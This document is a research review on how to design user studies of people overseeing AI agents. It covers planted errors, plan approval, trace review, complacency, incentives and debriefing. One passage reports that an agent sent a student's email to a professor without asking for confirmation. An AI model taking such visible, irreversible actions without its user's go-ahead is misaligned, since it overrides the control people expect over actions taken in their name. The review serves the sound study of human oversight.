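An agent's own errors are the ones its users will encounter, but their frequency varies widely between tasks. When participants worked with Magentic-UI live, they got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza and ten of twelve attempts to price the aquarium passes. Natural errors also become too rare to study as agents improve. As a compromise, He and colleagues chose some tasks for which the model had written a flawed plan.

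Researchers can plant errors as often as they need, but how many people catch them depends heavily on which errors the researchers invent. Dissanayake and colleagues planted a subtle defect in each of six programming tasks, and the share of participants who fixed it ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

### Resetting the environment

An agent changes its surroundings, so without a reset each participant starts with whatever the previous session left behind. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, the agent saved a schedule in the student's folder, which surprised eight of the 20 students. If the researchers had left such a file in place, the next student's agent might have found it and copied it.

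The simplest remedy is to save an image of the whole machine before the first session and restore it after each one. Magentic-UI makes this easier by keeping its browser and files in a container, a sealed-off environment that the researcher can delete and recreate. *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform on which people compare agents, sets up each environment on a cloud computer. The researcher also needs to clear the agent's memory, empty the test mailbox and fix the simulated date. One of He and colleagues' tasks was to book a flight for "tomorrow", which would be a different flight on each day of the study if the date were not fixed. Nobody can reset a live website, so a researcher who uses one should at least record what each participant saw.

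The main design choices in these studies were as follows.

| Study | People | What acted as the agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated services |
| Chen and colleagues, described below | 48 | A computer-use agent | Live web |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 in each of three studies | Magentic-UI, first live, then in recordings with GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Live web, then recordings |
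| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | A coding agent with planted defects, model not named | Purpose-built code editor |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 | OpenClaw, model not named | Invented files and a test email account |
| Shome and colleagues | 31 | Operator and Manus | Live commercial products |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 | A researcher | Web browser |

### Approving a plan before the agent acts

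Asking people to approve an agent's plan seems like a good safeguard, since they can stop a mistake before it happens. He et al. tested this with 248 people recruited online. For each of six tasks, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. About a quarter of the participants could only watch, a quarter could edit the plan, a quarter could correct each action, and the rest could both edit the plan and correct actions.

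Editing the plan helped with one task, in which the agent had put two currency trades into a single step and would therefore carry out only one of them. The agent never completed both trades when people could not edit the plan, but it completed both for 10 to 13% of the people who could. But people also spoiled correct plans. When they could edit the plan for setting an alarm but not correct the agent's actions, the success rate was 75%, compared with 95% when they could only watch. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% when people could edit both plans and actions. This gain was small and uncertain, and the people who could edit both had a higher mental workload.

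Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted any other plan. Trust was calibrated 75 to 97% of the time for the three tasks with good initial plans, but only 3 to 27% of the time for the three with flawed ones. The groups that could not edit the plans averaged 50 and 51%, and a person in those groups who trusted all six plans would have scored 50%.

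He et al. conclude that plausible plans mislead people, but their measure of calibration exaggerates the problem because it compares participants' predictions of an outcome with experts' ratings of a plan. The credit card plan had a mediocre rating, yet the agent repaid the card correctly in 78% of the runs that people only watched. A participant who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. Trusting the plan for a trip to Japan counted as calibrated because the plan had the top rating, even though the agent then tended to choose the wrong itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time.

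People's judgements of the finished work are better evidence. Of the participants who could only watch, 63% misjudged the result of the trip task. Nearly all the results were wrong, so more than half of these participants must have trusted an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could correct each action got a correct trip more often, but still only about 23% of the time.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more favourable results for plans. The study compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on the live web. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible.

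A simple formula shows why it is worth measuring the two effects separately. If $p$ is the chance that the agent takes a problematic action and $r$ is the chance that the person corrects it, the share of tasks left with a problem is

$$p\,(1 - r).$$

In a hypothetical example, an AI travel agent accepts a fare it shouldn't on 40 of 100 trips, and the employee corrects 30% of these mistakes, leaving 28 bad fares. If she first approves a plan and this reduces the mistakes to 20, correcting 30% of them leaves 14 bad fares. The harm has halved, although she is no better at noticing a bad fare. A researcher who counted only the bad fares at the end might conclude that approving the plan had made her more vigilant.

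Correction rates are also hard to compare between strategies when the errors arise naturally. If a plan prevents the obvious mistakes but leaves the subtle ones, people will correct a smaller share even when they watch just as carefully. Planting the same problematic action under every strategy would solve this.

Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about planning. A person can steer an agent away from a risky action without making its plan more accurate. The software He and colleagues used also required a strict format, so a careless edit could ruin a plan that would have worked. Chen and colleagues found that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. The Social Science Research Council draws a similar lesson from fieldwork in a biology laboratory.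 An approval button at the start does little to help people recognise these moments.

### Reviewing what the agent did

After the agent finishes, the supervisor can read its trace, a record of its steps. In Magentic-UI, the trace combines the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the live agent for several tasks at once. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed a log entry listing three items in the shopping cart when the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent guessed the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right price.

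The second study tested three shorter summaries of recorded runs by GPT-4o: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart shows, for example, that the agent visited the ticket page, but not that it misread the price. The evidence for the ranking is weak, however, because each summary came with different tasks and the best and worst differed by six judgements.

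For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged recorded runs by GPT-5, half of which had wrong answers. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

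The new interface may have made people faster, since they took 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But it also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident, with an average confidence of 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. With only 11 such judgements in each condition, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The checklist itself may have caused the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In Brunswik's terms, the tick was a cue of doubtful validity. A product that built its checklist from the agent's own reports would have the same problem.

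### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight, because a supervisor can feel careful and act carefully without finding any defects. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work, measured by how they rate their own confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to seek or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

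Each participant completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, contained a silent defect for another, and contained an obvious defect for the third. Participants could hand in code only after it passed a set of automated tests, which detected the obvious defects but not the silent ones. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

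In one task, the agent wrote code to total a gym member's charges, and the silent defect made the code ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The other 43 cases ended in different ways.

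| Where the check broke down | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| The participant investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

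Behavioural oversight was common but often useless. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required tests, but many never tried an input that could have exposed the defect. Asking the agent to "check" its code, for example, counts as doing more than the required tests but may reveal nothing.

Confidence was no better at indicating whether participants had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

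The amount of typing and mouse movement, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure, and gaze did not do so reliably. Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they did not. Some of that difference must be the time it took to repair the code, so a company could not assume that a quick review was a bad one.

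The definition of effective oversight suits programmers better than other supervisors. Four people recognised the defect but failed to repair it, so their oversight counts as ineffective. A supervisor who only has to approve or reject an agent's work would have done her job by recognising the defect. Counting these four as successes raises the detection rate from 39% to 45%.

After seeing how their first-round solutions had performed, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did not check more often, but they were better at recognising a defect. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The first round is therefore probably a better guide to how people behave when they have no particular reason to expect a hidden defect.

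Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, but only briefly, and a single success may be enough to undo this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. The idea is plausible, since trust in simulated cars also recovered quickly after a malfunction.

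### When the agent does more than people want

People can also object to an agent that has made no mistake. Pochampally and colleagues studied 20 computer science students who had used chatbots but had little experience delegating to agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. It found a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment to submit.

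The students trusted the agent least on the email task, where trust averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

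The researchers think people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. The assignment task was supposed to have the highest stakes, yet students' ratings for it resembled those for the low-stakes tasks. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could still check before submitting anything. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, at an average of 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse email. The tasks also came in the same order for everyone, so the email was always the second task students saw the agent do.

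The wish for confirmation is harder to explain away because it was much stronger for the email than for anything else. It is also a little surprising, since the task was to have the agent send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether participants think the agent is competent and whether they think it should have acted. Otherwise, a low trust rating could be mistaken for doubt about the agent's ability.

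This study does not show that a confirmation step would make emails better. It contained no planted errors, so it is unknown whether the students would have caught a wrong date or name in a preview. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could inspect the code before handing it in, but most silent defects remained.

### Not looking and misjudging the evidence

In the programming experiment, people relied on the required tests alone in only six of the 43 failures. In most of the others, they looked for evidence of a defect in the wrong place. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their third study, where people checked the agent's arithmetic or compared its text with the screenshots, but overlooked an error in another part of the process. They felt confident because they had checked something.

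People probably check an agent less when nobody is studying them. Participants in an experiment know that their job is to check the agent, and the programmers wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In separate interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one user described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, reports that several skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it because it takes too much time or attention. One of them felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Usage logs from deployed agents are better evidence of how often people check at work.

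Some people also check an agent's work, notice a problem and carry on. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, thought this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. An observer who saw only the final answer would assume the participant had missed the problem.

These failures need different remedies. An alarm can help someone who is not looking. *CURA* (2026) describes one that monitors a computer-use agent from outside and has a statistically controlled false-alarm rate. But an alarm that signals only that something may be wrong would not show a programmer that she should test a refund. She needs to know which requirements the tests left out, or enough about the subject to think of that test herself.

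Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough, because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but they fit Benk and Miller's finding that knowledge of the subject improves sensitivity. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company that wants better supervisors may therefore do better to choose people for their knowledge of the work than for their experience with AI agents.

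Agents have become much more capable since most of these studies, so the error rates are already out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when He and colleagues published their results, and a current agent would be unlikely to drop one of two currency trades because the two shared a step. The kinds of error will change too. Figures on how often people catch planted defects should stay accurate longer, since they depend more on the defects and the people than on the model.

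Checking may stay difficult for longer still, because a person needs to know what could be wrong with an agent's work however good the agent is. Better agents could make checking harder. They take on longer tasks, which leave more to review, and they have fewer visible failures to remind supervisors to be careful. But an agent that reliably listed its assumptions would make some errors much easier to find. Researchers can test both possibilities by planting the same defects in the work of an older and a newer agent and having people check it.

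## Choosing failures, stakes and instructions

For a researcher who plants errors in an agent's work, the hardest design choice is how many to plant. Good agents rarely make errors, but a session without any can't show whether participants catch them, and each error they notice changes how they treat later tasks.

If an agent fails on a share $p$ of its tasks, independently each time, the chance that a participant meets at least one failure in $n$ tasks is

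$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that a participant encounters a failure in a 20-task session is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%, so about four of 200 participants would encounter one. If the agent fails once in five tasks, about 99% of participants would.

| Failure rate | Participants who meet a failure | Participants needed for 40 such cases | Failure rate a participant expects after a typical session |
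|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 2,020 | 4.5% (no failures) |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | about 220 | 4.5% (no failures) |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | about 62 | 9% (one failure) |
| 1 in 5 | 99% | about 41 | 23% (four failures) |

### What a session teaches

The last column of the table shows the drawback of raising the failure rate, which is that participants come to expect more failures. The column is calculated for a participant who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $k$ failures in $n$ tasks, she should expect the next task to fail with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 tasks, that probability is 1/22 if none failed and 5/22 if four did. If she checks every booking after four failures, she is responding sensibly to the experiment, so her vigilance is poor evidence of how she would supervise a reliable agent at work.

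After a session of 20 tasks without a failure, a newcomer will still be too suspicious of an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks. She would need 998 tasks without a failure, or about 50 sessions, to expect failure that rarely. People with more experience will learn less from the session. Someone whose past use of agents amounts to 99 successful tasks and one failure starts by expecting a 1% failure rate, and four failures in 20 tasks raise this only to about 4%. Participants also learn only from failures they notice. A newcomer who misses two of the four failures will expect a 14% failure rate instead of 23%.

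*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real people with this kind of calculation. Each of the 240 participants, recruited online, worked with a simulated AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about pictures. A script made the assistant right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each time, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

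Biswas and colleagues first asked participants how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate, then used these predictions to calculate how far each person's estimate should move. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their predictions implied. Random error in the predictions could also make the real changes look too small, and the strictest quality check left fewer than half of the trials usable, though looser checks gave similar results. In any case, researchers should ask participants what failure rate they expect instead of assuming that they have learned the planted one.

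Beliefs also carried over between tasks that had little in common. When people ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they started the next about 3 points higher. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they felt sure of themselves. In an agent study, a mistake in a calendar task may therefore make participants more careful in a flight-booking task. Randomising task order spreads this effect evenly, and giving each group of participants only one failure rate prevents expectations formed at one rate from carrying over to another.

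### Rare failures are easier to miss

The failure rate also affects how well people detect failures. In visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

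*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. The criterion $c$ shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity $d'$ did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right. An agent study that gives feedback this often may therefore make rare failures harder to catch than they are at work, where feedback is slower.

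Part of this shift is rational. Suppose an employee glances at each booking and flags the doubtful ones, with a sensitivity of $d' = 2$. A flag leads to a check that costs €5 of her time, and a wrong booking that gets through costs €200, so catching one saves €195. The criterion that minimises her costs is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{5}{195}\right).$$

If one booking in five is wrong, $c$ is −1.14. She should flag at the slightest doubt, which catches 98% of the wrong bookings but also flags more than half of the good ones. If one in 1,000 is wrong, $c$ is 1.62, and she should flag much less readily, which catches only 27% of the wrong bookings, even though her eyesight and knowledge are the same. A company that measured a 98% catch rate in a session full of errors would be wrong to expect that rate from the same employee at work.

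Sensitivity is easier to measure when failures are frequent, but the result may not hold when they are rare. Caruso and colleagues' average supports the assumption that sensitivity stays the same, but *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention. A person whose attention has drifted is not weighing consequences, and may take in less of the evidence than she would in a busier session.

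Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied rare AI errors in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Participants looked for a T among similar letters while a simulated model drew a box around whatever it had classified as the T. Different groups had models that were right on 50 to 95% of the images. When the model was very accurate, people became less likely to notice its errors. They were also much worse at finding a T that the model had missed than at rejecting a box around the wrong letter, since nothing drew their attention to the missed T. Agents make both kinds of error. An employee can see a wrong hotel date on the page, but a visa requirement that the agent overlooked doesn't appear at all, so a study that plants only wrong entries will probably overestimate how many errors people catch.

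### Complacency after a steady record

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine detected some malfunctions and missed others. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, at a low or a high level, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught malfunctions very efficiently, and varying the routine's reliability made no difference.

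If an agent study lasts only 15 minutes and gives participants nothing else to do, they may be more vigilant than they would be during an ordinary morning at work. Having them answer emails while the agent works would make the session more realistic. Researchers should also keep the agent's reliability steady if the real product's is steady, since alternating good and bad stretches may keep people alert.

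Complacency can occur even when automation fails only once. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session, and more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true for a simple task and for several tasks done together, but not for a complex task done alone.

Recruiting experts or asking people to be careful may not help much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts become complacent too, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Instructions can still change what people catch. In a study by Matzen and colleagues, participants found more of the missed targets when the instructions stressed their own accuracy and the importance of images without a target.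 A researcher should therefore use the wording that real users would see, and keep it the same for every group unless the study compares wordings.

### Ways to plant failures

In the simplest design, every participant sees the agent work without error for a long time and then fail once, as planned by the researchers. No earlier failure has put participants on guard, but each person provides only one result, whether they caught the failure or not. If 20 of 40 people catch it, the true share could be from about 35% to 65%, and distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 93 people in each group. People are also more tired when the failure comes late, so a study of how a clean record affects vigilance needs breaks or a separate measure of fatigue.

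The timing of trust questions also matters. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies, neither about driving, with conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more. One used a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh. The other added up ratings from the whole session, which included more of the slow recovery when the failure came early. Asking everyone at the same interval after the failure avoids both problems.

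Giving groups different failure rates shows whether people adjust to the agent's reliability, which a single failure cannot show. The groups might meet one, two and four failures in 20 tasks. It is better to fix these numbers than to let software draw failures at random, because at a rate of 1 in 20 about 36% of participants would meet none. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relation between rarity and the shift in criterion, but most of their rare targets appeared in 2 to 5% of displays, so there is little evidence that the trend extends to lower rates, such as 1 in 1,000.

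Long sessions allow a lower failure rate, but only up to a point. To have an even chance of seeing at least one failure, a participant needs 69 tasks if the agent fails once in 100, and 693 if it fails once in 1,000. Completing 69 tasks is feasible if they are quick, such as approving calendar entries, but 693 would take weeks. Squeezing them into a few days would bore participants in a way that approving a few trips a day does not.

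Researchers can also vary how visible the errors are, using obvious errors to show participants that the agent can fail and subtle ones to test whether they look closely. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. Vigilance did rise briefly right after a visible failure, but these overall rates don't show it. A subtle error should therefore not directly follow an obvious one unless the study is about that brief rise.

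Different failures also damage trust by different amounts. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot that dropped an object, froze, or picked or placed the wrong thing. These failures lowered the robot's perceived reliability to different degrees, and later successes restored it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), ratings of an AI fell from about 95 to around 70 even when the people it missed were barely visible. Two studies with the same failure rate can therefore produce different levels of trust if they use different failures.

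Everyone must agree that the chosen failure is an error. One user in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Booking a hotel for the wrong night is more clearly an error.

Another problem is that planting several failures can improve the detection the researcher wants to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Scattering 50 more displays with a T among these, which raised the overall share with a target to 25%, made people better at finding the T in the original 250. So did adding a block in which half the displays had a T. Further experiments suggested that people did better because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit was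 mostly limited to targets resembling the added ones. Airports use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This is useful for keeping supervisors alert, but a researcher who plants five wrong dates is partly training people to find the later ones.

### Giving participants something to lose

A programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they had put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". In Matzen and colleagues' first experiment, which paid $2, 21 of 57 online participants clicked at random. Money can encourage cheating as well as effort. Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3 for good performance and excluded 35 of 293 submissions for offences such as trying to find the solutions in the website's code.

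The size of the bonus needs to fit the failure rate. If a €200 error occurs once in 1,000 trips, the average loss from approving a trip unread is 20 cents. In a study where one trip in 20 goes wrong, an error that costs the participant €4 gives the same average loss. Keeping the loss at €200 would make checking 50 times as worthwhile as it is at work. But losing €4 feels less serious than losing €200, so a researcher who raises the failure rate can preserve the average incentive to check or the seriousness of each error, but not both.

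Higher stakes do not cancel the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for some targets helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

Participants may care about their reputation even if money doesn't motivate them. A researcher might tell them that a colleague will travel on the bookings, or that they will have to explain their approvals later. This suits a study of employees who answer to someone, but would make private users look more careful than they are. Simulated harm, such as a traveller stranded without medicine, costs nothing and can motivate people more than a small bonus, as the survival story in the robot maze did, but it also makes the session feel more like a game or a test.

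### Suspicion, cover stories and honesty

Participants in a study of an AI agent may guess that the agent will go wrong at some point. Demand characteristics are cues from which participants infer what a study is about and how they should behave, such as a prominent "report an error" button. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with scripted manipulative chatbot messages, let participants flag messages but also recorded whether they chose the options the chatbot favoured, a measure that doesn't depend on pressing a button. It also left its questionnaires on trust and susceptibility to misinformation until after the tasks to avoid priming participants.

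How much suspicion matters depends on what the study is for. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 people in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the effects of the treatments. Suspicion that makes everyone equally careful may leave relative validity intact, but it makes estimates of missed errors too low. Being watched can also lower these estimates. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall, although they still did worse on rare ones.

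Participants don't always suspect deception. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people clicked on targets with the supposed help of a sham AI, and none suspected deception even when an interviewer asked about it. But that study included no conspicuous failure, such as an agent booking the wrong night.

A good cover story is true but incomplete. *Can Humans Detect AI?* recruited people for research on "how people use AI writing tools", which was accurate but broader than its hypothesis. Researchers can likewise advertise an agent study as research on how people work with AI travel agents. Their instructions can warn that the agent sometimes makes mistakes without specifying when, much as Matzen and colleagues told participants that the model might not always be accurate.

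False statements about reliability are worse, both ethically and because they make the results harder to interpret. If a researcher says that the agent is 99.9% accurate and then plants an error in one task out of 20, a participant who approves everything without reading it is acting on the researcher's word. Calling this overtrust would be unfair, and the result would mostly show that people believe researchers. Ethics committees are also likely to ask whether the study would work without the deception, and here it usually would.

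The consent form should cover anything that might affect someone's decision to take part, including recording, possible distress and how mistakes affect pay. It can also state that the researcher will explain some details only at the end. Knowing this may make participants a little more watchful, but they will have agreed to the delay.

At the end of the session, the researcher should first ask participants what they thought the study was about and whether they expected the agent to fail. She should then reveal the planted error, explain why she kept it secret and offer to delete their data. She should tell people who missed the error how many others missed it too. Participants also need to know that the researcher caused the failure, because beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another and they may otherwise distrust a real product without good reason.

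Excluding everyone who reports suspicion would artificially lower the catch rate, because people who caught the error are more likely to say afterwards that they had seen it coming. It is safer to report the result for all participants first, then report it without those who reported suspicion as a check.

### A worked design

Suppose a company wants to know whether warnings beside unusual bookings help staff catch an agent's mistakes after the agent has performed well for a long time. A researcher recruits 200 people who arrange travel at work and randomly assigns half to see the warnings.

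1. **Tasks.** Each participant reviews 20 trips in a copy of a booking site while answering routine emails. The session takes about an hour, with a short break halfway. Participants can open every booking page and may leave when they finish, so checking costs them time.
2. **Failure.** The agent makes one mistake, on a trip chosen at random from the 16th to the 19th. A third of each group gets a hotel for the wrong night, a third a flight to the wrong airport, and a third a ticket in the wrong name. In a pilot, the researcher tells people that an error is present and keeps only errors that nearly all of them can find.
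3. **Warnings.** In the warning group, a warning appears beside the mistake and beside three correct but unusual bookings, so that a warning doesn't simply give away the answer.
4. **Stakes.** Everyone gets a fair fixed payment and a €10 bonus. Approving a wrong booking costs €4 of the bonus, and rejecting a correct one costs 50 cents. The researcher applies these rules exactly as stated.
5. **Instructions.** Participants read that the agent usually gets bookings right but can make mistakes, and that they are responsible for what they approve.
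6. **Measures.** The main result is the share of each group that rejects or corrects the faulty booking. The software also logs which pages people open. Participants estimate how many of the agent's next 100 trips will contain a mistake, once at the start and once after the tenth trip, well before the failure.
7. **Second part.** After a break, the researcher openly says that 10 of the next 40 short itineraries contain an error and asks participants to find them. This gives an estimate of each person's $d'$ without any secrecy. The suspicion questions come before this part, and the full explanation comes after it.

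With 100 people in each group, the study has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. If the warning helps only in the first part, participants could already recognise the errors but were not looking for them. If it helps in neither part, the researcher can check the page logs to see whether participants opened the booking pages and overlooked the mistake, or never opened them.

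## Novelty effects and change over time

A participant who has spent an hour approving trips is still a beginner. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If people trust and check an agent differently after weeks of use, a single session shows only how they behave during a short early stage.

During a first session, the participant gets used to the equipment, such as a headset or the steering of a simulated car, and to having an automated system do the work. At the same time, she learns from the system's successes and failures how far she can rely on it. New equipment and new systems cause novelty effects, which are behaviours that appear because something is new and fade with use. Learning from the system's record is often what the researcher wants to study, and it is not a novelty effect because it would also happen at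 work.

Unfamiliar equipment makes people worse at taking over from the automation than they would be in their own car. It may also make them rely on the automation more, because doing the task by hand is harder than usual. It could lower or raise reported trust, since a participant may blame the automation for a jerky picture or like the automation because the headset is fun.

People tend to be cautious with an unfamiliar automated system, so they trust it less and watch it more than they will later, but curiosity may lead them to use it more often at first. As they gain experience, their trust rises when the system succeeds and falls when it fails. A session that ends after a few successes will therefore tend to underestimate long-term users' trust, and one with many planted failures may underestimate it further.

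### Two attempts at an evacuation

In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people used a mouse and keyboard to try to escape from a smoky virtual school within three minutes. They could also collect items for a cash bonus, which they lost if they did not get out in time. A "nudging" robot headed straight for the exit and came back only if it lost sight of the participant. A "waiting" robot stayed close and led the way only when the participant pressed a button. Everyone did one round with each robot, in random order and on different routes.

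In the first round, participants rated the nudging robot as clearer, more helpful and more trustworthy than the waiting robot, and those who had it got closer to the exit. In the second round, they rated the waiting robot as high as the nudging robot or slightly higher, and the two groups were equally close to the exit after two minutes. About as many people escaped with one robot as with the other in each round, but the totals left little room for a difference, since only two of the 20 participants escaped in the first round and 17 escaped in the second.

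Participants had practised with the controls for as long as they liked, so getting better at steering probably explains little of this improvement, although a few still struggled to steer. The practice did not include an evacuation, so they learned that task during the first run. Several said they had underestimated the size of the building, and eight of the 20 said they had tried to be faster the second time.

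An average of the two rounds would show a moderate preference for the nudging robot that appeared in neither round. Discarding the first round as practice would be worse because, as Hu and colleagues point out, most people in a real evacuation are evacuating for the first time. The second round is the better model for an employee who uses an agent every day. The evidence for a change between rounds is limited because only ten people used each robot in each round, and everyone in the second round had just used the other robot.

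### Checking less after each success

In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 people imagined going on a four-week safari and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. On each of 28 imagined days, they chose between an interesting jungle trip, shown on video, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three days in a row. The 64 participants who did not check on those days lost the cat.

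| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Almost 80% of the rise in trust came in the first imagined week. Checks fell by 28% between the first week and the third. Boredom may explain part of this decline, because checking meant watching the dull video again.

Ullrich and colleagues interpret the decline as growing overtrust. Three weeks of successful feeding justified checking less often, but not stopping altogether. Participants knew that the cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day would have kept it safe.

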